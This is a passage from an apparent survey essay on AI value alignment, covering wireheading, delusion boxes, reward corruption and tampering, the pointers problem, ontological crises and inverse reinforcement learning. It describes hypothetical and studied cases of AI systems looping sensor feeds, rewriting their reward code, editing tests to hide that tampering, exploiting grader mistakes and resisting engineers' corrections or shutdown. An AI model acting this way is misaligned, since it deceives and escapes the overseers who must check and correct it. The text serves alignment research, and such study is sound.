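0.6 × C(safe) + 0.4 × (1 − C(safe)) = 0.8,

and its solution is C(safe) = 2, with −1 left over for trouble. These can't be probabilities. Even a child who is always safe produces a calm picture only 60% of the time, so this camera is compatible only with preferences for calm pictures between 40% and 60%.

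Translation fails in another way when an agent can loop the picture. A calm picture then fits both a safe child on a live feed and a child in any condition on a looped one. A preference for calm pictures is therefore compatible with many preferences over states, and the mathematics can't determine which one the parent had in mind.

The two forms are interchangeable when each state produces a distinct observation. Champion and colleagues emphasize that an agent can run on either form, and they leave open whether the choice affects behavior.

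In the child example, the robot acts differently depending on whether its preferences are over pictures or states. Suppose its preference over states puts 99% on safety and is neutral about whether the feed is live or looped. This implies a preference of 99.5% for calm pictures, so the two sets of preferences are compatible. Each combination of child and feed produces a definite picture, so ambiguity is 0. The robot chooses the action with the lower G. With preferences over pictures, G is about 0.21 for tending the child and 0.005 for looping the feed, so the robot loops the feed. With preferences over states, G is about 0.84 for tending and 2.31 for looping, so it tends the child.

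Active inference is usually said to make agents curious, and curiosity favors tending here. Under the observation form, we can rewrite G as the expected penalty for unwanted observations minus the information the agent expects to gain about the state. Tending has an information bonus of 0.325 because a live picture shows how the child is, while looping has none. But the bonus is too small to outweigh the risk of an alarming picture.

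If the robot's preference for calm pictures were weaker, below about 96%, it would tend the child. But a weaker preference isn't always safer, because in this theory a preference is partly a frequency to match. A robot whose preference over states puts only 70% on safety would loop the picture, because a 0.5 chance of safety is closer to its target than 0.9 by this measure. Maximizing ordinary expected utility doesn't have this effect.

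*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) makes the agent's curiosity easier to judge by treating information gain as a reward that depends on the agent's belief state. The usual formula gives information a weight of 1. This weight was close to optimal in several standard problems, but in a test where mistakes carried small penalties, it made the agent gather more information than was useful.

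The table collects the results for the robot.

| What the score depends on | Tend | Loop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sent for a calm picture | 0.9 | 1 | Loop |
| Inner critic that sees only the screen | 0.9 | 1 | Loop |
| History, counting calm pictures | 0.9 | 1 | Loop |
| History, counting calm pictures but not loops | 0.9 | 0 | Tend |
| The child's safety in the agent's model | 0.9 | 0.5 | Tend |
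| Belief, from an estimator that knows about the loop | 0.9 | 0.5 | Tend |
| Belief, from an estimator that sees only the picture | 0.9 | 1 | Loop |
| Active inference over pictures (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.005 | Loop |
| Active inference over states (lower is better) | 0.84 | 2.31 | Tend |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the looped picture in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program d the agent chooses. When the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use the box.

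The reinforcement-learning agent would set its reward to 1 forever. It needs to be fairly sure that the box exists, because it would otherwise give up real reward for nothing. Let P be the probability of a box and r̄ the average reward the agent can earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), if we generously assume perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

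P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The agent has to be about 91% sure if honest work earns a reward of r̄ = 0.9, as tending the child does, but only 67% sure if r̄ = 0.5.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain sequence of observations, would have the box display that sequence as soon as this was quicker than bringing it about in the world. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly guessing its next observation, so it would have the box display something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, would avoid constant use of the box, because data it wrote itself teaches it nothing.

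I don't find the knowledge-seeking agent very reassuring. Its goal is to learn about the child, which is different from keeping the child safe, and it might leave the window open if that would teach it more. Ring and Orseau also present their results as "statements" with "arguments," which they distinguish from theorems with proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace the reward part of its observation, so it can still see the rest of the world accurately. It needs to do so if other things in the world can rewrite its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau find that the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive with its code intact. A robot that has tampered with its reward in this way may therefore remain alert, especially to anyone who might come to undo the tampering.

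### Learning from a corrupted signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that even a better learner can't tell from the reward signal alone that the looped picture is a cheat. In the paper's model, each state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent receives C(R(s)), where C is a corruption that can differ from state to state.

Suppose the robot receives 0.9 for tending and 1 for looping. In one possible world, the reward for looping is corrupted, and tending is truly worth 0.9 and looping 0. In another, the reward for tending is corrupted, and tending is truly worth 0.1 and looping 1. The robot receives the same numbers in both worlds, however long it experiments. If it always tends, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.9 in the second. If it always loops, it loses 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second. Splitting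 its time evenly minimizes its worst-case loss, which is then 0.45 in either world.

The theorem generalizes this. If the designer doesn't rule out any true rewards or corruptions in advance, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. So the agent needs information besides the reward signal to determine which rewards to trust.

Everitt and colleagues suggest two remedies for corrupt reward. The first is "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward in one state while it is in another, as when the robot asks a neighbor whether looping the picture is a good idea. This works if the agent has a source it knows to be sound, or if the sound sources for each state outnumber the corrupt ones. The second is for the agent to pick at random among all the states whose observed reward is high enough. If 100 states look excellent and 5 of them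 are corrupt, it lands in a corrupt one about 5% of the time, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward might choose a corrupt one every time. Random selection requires corruption to be rare and good states to be common.

### Changing the rule or changing what it sees

A robot whose reward function reads the screen can cheat by looping the picture or by rewriting the function to give a reward of 1 for an empty bed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate problems because a remedy for one may not prevent the other.

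To keep the agent from rewriting its reward function, they propose that it evaluate possible futures with its current one. The agent then rates a future in which an empty bed earns 1 as bad, because an empty bed earns nothing under the current function. But if the current function rewards calm pictures, the agent will still loop calm pictures on the screen.

The proposal has two versions, and both have problems. In one, the agent takes into account that it will follow any new reward function it is given, so it has a reason to protect the current one, even from engineers who want to correct a mistake in it. In the other, the agent ignores this, so it has no reason to protect the reward function or tamper with it, but it may start projects that it abandons once the function changes. If people teach the reward function while the agent is operating, the agent may also try to influence what they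 teach. Preventing this requires further remedies, such as basing the reward on what people would have taught if the agent had not interfered.

To guard against falsified inputs, Everitt and colleagues recommend computing reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of its latest observation. This is close to Hibbard's proposal and makes the same assumptions. The agent needs an accurate model that includes the effects of its own tampering, and the designer has to find the part of that model that represents whether the child is safe. The agent must also have no reason to corrupt its own beliefs, so it matters whether it judges the future with its present beliefs or its future ones.

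### Does a trained agent want reward at all?

All of these results concern agents that plan to maximize something the designer wrote down. Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) questions whether training produces such agents. A common training rule, called policy gradient, adjusts a network's parameters θ after each action:

θ ← θ + α × A × ∇ ln π(a | o).

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the network picks action a after observation o, α is the step size, and A measures how much better than expected the reward was. The observation is an input to the network, but A need not be. It determines only how strongly the training algorithm makes the action more or less likely next time. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves thoughts and habits into the agent, and the trained agent need not want reward.

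This makes exploration important. Suppose the robot loops the picture with probability p and otherwise tends the child, and that looping gets 0.1 more reward on average. In the simplest two-action version of the rule, the average push towards looping is proportional to p × (1 − p) × 0.1. This push is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. At p = 0 it is zero, so a robot that never tries looping never learns to do it, even though looping would get more reward. Turner adds that a robot that already cares about the child, and foresees that looping would change what it cares about, has a reason not to try it.

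I think he is right that a theorem about reward maximizers doesn't apply to a trained network until someone shows that the network is one. But the argument has limits. With enough exploration and training, the same rule does push the robot towards looping. And some agents look ahead with a learned model that predicts reward and choose the plan with the highest prediction, so predicted reward is their target by construction.

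Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable planner of this kind would wirehead. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that sends the number to the agent. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward is the number on the box, and that reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The card earns full reward, so the agent accepts the second hypothesis.

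Their argument assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, loses little by running the test, and has no strong built-in bias toward the first hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent is trying to get reward, whatever reward turns out to be. Turner disputes this last assumption. A parent who discovers that the calm picture comes from a recording learns something about the screen but still has the same goal.

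Ajeya Cotra gave a different reply in 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Human graders make mistakes, and a model that understands its training can exploit those mistakes. A model that simply tries to be helpful and honest will sometimes lose reward by telling graders what they don't want to hear, so training that favors higher reward should favor the model that exploits their mistakes. This can happen even if the model didn't want reward at first, as long as thoughts about what graders reward occur often enough for training to strengthen them. Turner has conceded that language models can have such thoughts from the start.

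*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) provides some direct evidence on tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, from political flattery to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, an opportunity it had never had in training. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model without the training on gaming never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. The rate was only about 0.14%, and the researchers had designed the training tasks to lead towards this behavior. But Turner's argument makes the step from flattery to rewriting a reward function somewhat surprising, unless training had strengthened something as general as "find what scores well."

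The newest evidence also supports this. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. Because the model had to infer what the grader wanted, it looks more like Hibbard's agent, with "the grader approves" in place of "the child is safe," than like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent. Neither study can show whether a model wants approval or the recorded score.

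A robot that wanted its grader's considered approval and one that wanted a high score on record would both loop the picture if the grader saw only the screen. If the grader planned to go upstairs in the morning, the first robot would have a reason to tend the child, while the second would have a reason to get to the record before the grader did.

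## If values are about concepts, what in the world are the concepts about?

Hibbard's robot tends the child because its utility depends on a variable in its model, "the child is safe." But someone has to find that variable. The parent's idea of safety is part of the parent's model of the world, and the robot learns a different one. The robot's model might describe the room entirely in temperatures and gas concentrations, with no variable that matches what the parent means by "safe."

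### Values inside a model

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives this difficulty a precise form. He replaces the person with an ideal reasoner, so none of the trouble comes from human irrationality. The agent has a causal model, a network of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. It chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where u is its utility function and do(a) means that the agent performs a and follows the effects along the arrows. Nearly all the variables are latent. The model contains trees, cars and other people's moods, while the agent's raw data are more like counts of photons.

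No one can hold the whole world in mind, so Wentworth lets the model work like a computer program that calculates a variable only when it is needed. The agent never has to calculate its total utility either, because it only needs to compare its options. If u adds up the happiness of eight billion people and an action affects three of them, the agent can ignore the rest. Its utility function can therefore include people it will never think about and, as with Parfit's stranger, outcomes it will never hear about.

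This agent seems to value the actual state of the world, so tricking it into thinking that other people are happy doesn't give it what it wants. But the things it values also seem to be variables in its model, and the world may contain nothing that matches them, so the two claims are hard to combine. The input to u can't be a complete physical description of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

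The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model. It includes saying what "correspond" means. Some cases look promising. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien would have a reason to notice them. (Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" tries to build a general answer on this observation.)

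### Killings that stay out of the news

Wentworth's opening example is an AI that learns what someone wants by having them rank possible worlds from pictures. Some worlds contain a genocide in a country the person rarely hears about. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show a mass grave, but the pictures often don't show one. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

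This effect could be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI shows the person 50 pictures of each world. Signs of the killings appear in 2% of pictures if the press covers the killings and in 0.1% if a government censors the press. The person then notices the killings 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of the time with press coverage and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of the time with censorship. In the rankings, censorship would therefore look almost as good as preventing the killings.

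The AI has optimized the person's estimate of their utility, E[u(X)], but the person cared about u(X) itself. Wentworth points out that this diagnosis assumes u(X) has a real value, which the estimate can differ from. The assumption seems safe here, because either people were killed or they weren't.

An obvious remedy is for the AI to describe what it could do and have the person rank the actions. This would stop some tricks, since a parent would rank "play an old recording on the screen" very low. But the person now has to work out E[u(X) | do(the AI's action)] in their own model, and that can go wrong in several ways:

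- They can't trace all the effects of a complicated action.
- Their model may be wrong. A parent who has never heard of carbon monoxide might approve of sealing every gap around the window in a room with a gas heater.
- The action may have no place in their model at all, as genetic engineering would have had none for a premodern thinker.

It is also hard to check whether someone's model is good enough for this purpose. We usually test a model by how well it predicts observations, but here it has to be right about latent variables, and two models can predict the same images while representing different latent variables behind them.

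### Ghosts

Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, what should an AI trying to help this person do? Showing them more pictures won't help, because there are no facts about ghosts that could make their estimate more accurate. This differs from the killings example, where the person's estimate could be wrong but was about something real.

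Several commenters on Wentworth's post saw no problem here. "If ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" makes sense whether or not ghosts exist. At worst, a machine would waste some effort on things that aren't there, as people already do.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers," replied in 2021 with a harder version. In his example, people in a society explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors. Learning that there are no ghosts would undermine their reasons for all of these. A believer's mind might still determine in advance how they would react to the news, in which case an AI could predict the reaction. Demski therefore adds that the believer doesn't trust their own reaction and would want to think carefully before deciding what to value next.

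This version answers the commenters, but it applies only when a value supports many others and the person has no ready replacement for it. Most mistaken beliefs don't involve such a value. For example, someone who lights incense for ghosts may also like the smell or the custom.

### When the model changes

An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its old goals no longer have a clear meaning. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which describes a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it has to work out what its goal now requires. The Alignment Forum's entry *ontological crisis* gives a human example, a believer who loses faith in God.

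A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's observations, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes, but de Blanc rejects this because it invites wireheading.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Suppose U assigns a number to each state t of the old model. A translation φ takes each state s of the new model to a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average

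U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t),

where the sum runs over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The two translations should let each model stand in for the other:

1. Start with a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
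3. Translate the prediction back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, and also compare the observations that each model predicts.

He measures every mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

In his worked case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation found by the search was:

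| New square | Old square | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The method doesn't need labels for the squares, because the agent's sensors identify the ends and its moves reveal the order of the middle squares. If the old utilities were 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

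De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several inferior answers, and the table shows the best of ten runs.

A more serious limitation is that the choice of φ does not depend on U. Suppose a robot's old model of a child has two states, "asleep," which always produces a calm picture, and "in trouble," which always produces an alarming one. Its new model adds "overcome by gas," which also produces a calm picture, and each condition lasts all night. Because φ is chosen to preserve the old model's predictions, it translates the new state as "asleep," since "in trouble" would predict an alarming picture. The robot then gives a child overcome by gas the full utility of a sleeping child.

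A review of *The Pointers Problem* suggests preparing for new models in advance. The designer starts with a loose ontology that leaves many details open. Every more detailed hypothesis the agent considers must include a map back to that ontology, so the utility function applies to all of them. This removes the ontological crisis, but the loose ontology can never change, so it must have room for whatever the agent might discover.

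### Looking for diamonds

The examples so far assume that the designer can read the agent's model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, drops that assumption. It poses the problem of writing a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the thought experiment leaves out the complexity of human values.

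A designer can't give this goal to AIXI, the idealized agent from the previous section. One of the programs AIXI considers may contain a perfect simulation of every atom, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in an arbitrary program. The designer knows only what the program's output means, so AIXI could at most pursue pictures of diamonds.

Suppose the designer instead restricts the agent to hypotheses written in a readable format that describes every possible universe as made of indivisible atoms, as in physics around 1900. The format labels carbon atoms 6, and the utility function counts each atom labeled 6 that is bonded to exactly four others with that label. The function can therefore be applied to every hypothesis the agent considers.

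But real atoms are divisible, and experiments will reveal this. None of the agent's hypotheses can describe a nucleus directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. It ignores the carbon around it, which it believes is simulated.

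This agent never has a crisis in de Blanc's sense, because it can't give up its ontology. It also behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics but cares only about diamonds made of indivisible atoms. Giving every quantum universe a probability of zero has the same effect on choices as giving them all the same utility.

An AI could run into this problem without discovering new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about carbon. It could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would need to find "programmers" in its new model.

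### What should inherit the value?

People seem to handle many of these changes without difficulty. The comment *which values are stable under ontology* points out that we kept valuing people after learning that they are collections of atoms. It says someone who loses their faith either valued something that survives the loss, such as a sense of purpose, or valued having an accurate picture of reality all along.

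The point about atoms is convincing, but the point about faith is less so, because whatever a former believer goes on to want, we can say they wanted it all along.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value that other thing in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could conclude that the moving particles are heat. The article recommends the second response but acknowledges that physics doesn't require it, since someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

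The rule works well for heat because particle motion closely matches the old concept. It gives less guidance when a concept turns out to cover different things. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers as well as that of fires, they would have to decide whether both still counted. Carbon-14 raises a similar question because it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts it as carbon by allowing any number of neutrons, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have made that choice. Similarly, once we describe a person in terms of brain regions and abilities, we have to decide how much a chimpanzee counts, since it has many of the same ones.

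A new ontology can also bring different people's values closer together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines an egoist and a utilitarian who both come to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, who already cared about everyone's pleasure. But a reasonable egoist will start giving some weight to people who are "partially them." The egoist may feel that this is the same value as before, though it now leads to different actions.

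### Several problems under one name

Demski argued in 2021 that readers of Wentworth's post were discussing several related problems as if they were one:

- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean to apply their values more accurately than they can themselves.
- An AI has to aim at human values before it knows what they are.
- Many different values fit the same behavior.
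- An AI and a person may divide the world into different things.
- An AI that aims to satisfy people's values may find it easier to change the values.

In his view, Wentworth's post is mostly about mismatched ontologies and partly about the difficulty of evaluating whole worlds. The killings mainly illustrate people's limited ability to evaluate worlds, while the ghosts mainly illustrate mismatched ontologies.

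Demski also doubts that translation is always the right response to a mismatch. Suppose people think of depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI models it only as a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression is gone, and adopting their model would waste its better understanding. Demski suggests that it should use models that people have reason to believe track depression well. We can trust an excellent psychiatrist to recognize depression better than we do, even if we couldn't follow her theory. This is a better target than agreement with our own estimates, which an AI could achieve by fooling us. But it depends on people judging well whom to trust.

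One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that finding a concept is different from getting a machine to care about it. An alien could learn exactly what we mean by happiness and not care whether we are happy. Wentworth replied that a pointer has to be usable. Suppose we train an AI to get us to press a button, and we promise to press it if the AI designs a fusion generator. The AI may know what we want and still give us a design whose dangers we will notice only after pressing the button. Its understanding doesn't help until we can connect our training signal to it. The distinction still seems useful, because ghosts make it hard to find the concept, whereas the button example shows that a concept the AI already has can be hard to use.

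Another commenter denied that people have one true set of values to point to, just as there is no one true fraction for π. We can use 3, 22/7 or 355/113, depending on how much accuracy we need. Wentworth accepts that people probably have preferences between only some pairs of outcomes. We can represent such a person with several utility functions and say that they prefer A to B only when A scores higher on all of them. For someone torn between a career abroad and an aging parent, the career might score higher on one function and the parent on another. But "a successful career" and "my parent is all right" are latent variables, so each function still has the pointers problem.

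That answers the worry about incomplete rankings, but not the commenter's other point, that different models of the same person can imply different values. Wentworth compares the person to a robot with a utility function written into its code. That function stays the same however we describe the robot, but no one has found comparable code in a human brain.

Demski also objects to imposing a method of translation from outside, because people have preferences about how to revise their values. A parent who learns about carbon monoxide would probably say at once that "safe" had always meant free of it. Someone who stops believing in ancestral ghosts might want months to think, and might resent a machine that had already calculated their new values. So Demski wants the machine to learn how people would, on reflection, want to handle such discoveries.

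Because the machine can influence what a person comes to think, we still have to decide which version of the person it should serve. Demski considers a machine that always serves the person's current values. It has little reason to manipulate the person, though its aims will change whenever theirs do. A machine that serves the values the person had when they switched it on would be more consistent. But it might go on tending the ancestors' shrine after its owner had lost her faith, and resist when she tried to turn it off.

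## What can a machine learn about values from behaviour and feedback?

A machine needs a way to find out what a person values, whichever version of that person it serves. Most proposals have it learn this from what people do or from how they judge what the machine has done.

### Working backwards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behavior given a reward function. Suppose a robot watches a parent get up from the sofa, climb the stairs and look into a bedroom. A robot that only copied the parent would climb the same stairs, but one that inferred the parent's goal could do something useful even in a house without stairs.

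The Bayesian version of IRL scores each candidate reward function R by how well it predicts the behavior. For a series of states s and actions a,

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(R) × Π π(a | s, R),

where π(a | s, R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would choose a in state s. To calculate this, the learner needs a theory of how people turn rewards into actions. The usual theory is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. If one of two options is better by an amount d, the person picks it with probability

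σ(βd) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably they choose well. With β = 2 and d = 1, they pick the better option about 88% of the time.

The formula uses s for both the state in the learner's model and the situation as the person saw it, which assumes that the two are the same. Most methods also assume that the person predicted the results of each action using the learner's model of the world. The pointers problem is therefore present before learning begins. For example, a robot whose model contains only temperatures and gas concentrations can only find rewards for those quantities, so it may explain an opened window as a preference for 18°C.

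### Too many rewards fit

Even if the person and the machine describe the world in the same way, many reward functions will fit what the person does. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Some of it goes away if the person always acts optimally and the machine can watch them in enough different environments.

People don't always act optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much trouble this causes. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner," which turns rewards into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The machine sees only the behavior. Suppose a parent goes upstairs whenever the video feed from the bedroom dies. Any of these descriptions would fit:

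- The parent wants the child to be safe and plans sensibly.
- The parent wants nothing at all and has a planner that sends them upstairs whenever the feed dies.
- The parent gets a reward for taking whatever action they do take, and always grabs the nearest reward.
- The parent wants the child to be in danger but plans so badly that they always do what would suit the opposite aim.

More observation can't help, because all four descriptions predict every action the parent will ever take.

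Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior. So a program for any description that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone.
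2. The parent who wants nothing and the parent who is rewarded for everything take only a few lines more than the behavior alone.
3. These empty descriptions are therefore about as short as any description that fits can be.

The hypothesis that the parent wants the child in danger is no easier to rule out, because negating both the reward and the planner adds little complexity.

A sensible description should be longer than the empty ones, because it has to record how the person goes wrong. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the sensible description is longer with examples, and call it a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable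 programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to make mistakes, and that it can't learn these from behavior alone. People must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about when a friend is being foolish.

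It would be bad news if these assumptions had to be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their worst case puts the person's quirks on exactly the actions in the data, which would be remarkably unlucky. For people whose choices respond more smoothly to reward, they prove that

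average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person,

where c is a constant that depends on how behavior varies with reward. Halving the error in the model halves this limit. (The model's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.) Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model were right, so they don't address the parent who wants the child in danger. Their result should encourage a designer who has a roughly correct theory of human mistakes, but it doesn't provide one.

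### Values that no choice reveals

Parfit wanted a stranger to recover from an illness, though nothing he did afterwards made any difference to it. No amount of watching his choices would have revealed this. Suppose a person's utility is u, which depends on what they do, plus v, which depends on how some distant strangers are getting on. When the person compares actions a and b, the strangers' part cancels:

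[u(a) + v] − [u(b) + v] = u(a) − u(b).

A person who cannot affect certain strangers will make the same choices whether the value they place on those strangers' welfare is large, zero or negative. This becomes dangerous once the person owns a machine that can affect those strangers. If the machine treats the missing evidence as indifference, it may sacrifice them for a small benefit to its owner.

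Even close to home, people value many things they have never had an occasion to choose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, but anyone can guess how he would feel about it, because a scorpion threatens his health. He proposes that machines should likewise infer values from other values. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

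V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome x.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −100 to her and the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for itself, the shot is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. A simple IRL learner might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and would then keep recommending shots after she became immune. A learner that modelled her reason for wanting the shot would calculate that its value had fallen to zero. It could also infer that she would want to avoid a person with flu.

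De Font-Reaulx's method works well in the scorpion case but less well in the strangers case, because Miriam's concern for her own health doesn't show how much she cares about other people's. The machine would need some evidence that she values their health, and the easiest way to get it might be to ask her.

### When people picture the task differently

A person may also choose badly because they understand the task in simpler terms than the machine does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't know about bike lanes and stands in one. A machine that assumes everyone knows about bike lanes might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them.

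The researchers call a person's simplified picture of a task a "construal." Ordinary IRL assumes that the person plans with the true transition function T, which specifies where each action leads. Rane and colleagues let the learner infer the person's version, T̃, together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | behavior) ∝ P(R, T̃) × Π π(a | s, R, T̃).

They tested this on small mazes. In their story, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. In some mazes, the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she hasn't noticed that some buildings are unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. The mazes show unlocked parts as light blue notches in dark blue blocks, and the two destinations as a pink square and a yellow square.

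The hardest case is a walker who prefers pink but ignores the notches. This walker reaches pink in one maze, where the way is open, and settles for yellow in the other two. A simplified calculation shows why the two learners disagree. Suppose walkers go to their preferred square 95% of the time when they think both are within reach, and all the possibilities are equally likely at first.

| Walker | Probability of pink once, then yellow twice |
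|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A learner that considers only the top two rows gives a 95% probability that the walker prefers yellow, while one that considers all four gives a 91% probability that the walker prefers pink. The same happened in the real simulations, where the ordinary learner gave the wrong answer with high confidence and the learner that also inferred the construal was right. The two learners did about equally well in the other three cases.

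Rane and colleagues then showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred pink and had realized that the notches were passable.

| Walker | People who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 99% |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 98% |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 98% |

People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that inferred construals (p = 0.029) and at 0.757 with those of the ordinary learner (p = 0.242). Each correlation rests on only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence by itself. The 70% is more convincing, because the ordinary learner's reasoning would have led people to answer "yellow." The peer-reviewed version by Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), under the same title, adds a test comparing how often people inferred a preference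 for pink in the two cases where the walker ignored the notches, and finds a significant difference (χ² = 40.05, p < 0.0001).

The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know what that person might have missed, but not how often they do so unprompted. The researchers had likewise programmed the learner to consider that a walker might ignore notches. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list of such possibilities wouldn't be enough outside the maze.

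They also give a mathematical limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch,

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and the mismatch measures how far T̃ is from T. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and an overlooked notch (a mismatch of 2), the limit is 180. But total discounted reward can only vary between −10 and 10 here, so no learner could lose more than 20. The mazes are much better evidence that ignoring construals does harm.

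In all these cases, the person's model of the world is a simplified version of the machine's. The machine can consider that Alice has overlooked a door it knows about, but it is much harder for it to consider that she thinks in terms of something missing from its own model, such as her ancestors' ghosts.

### Feedback from people who see only part

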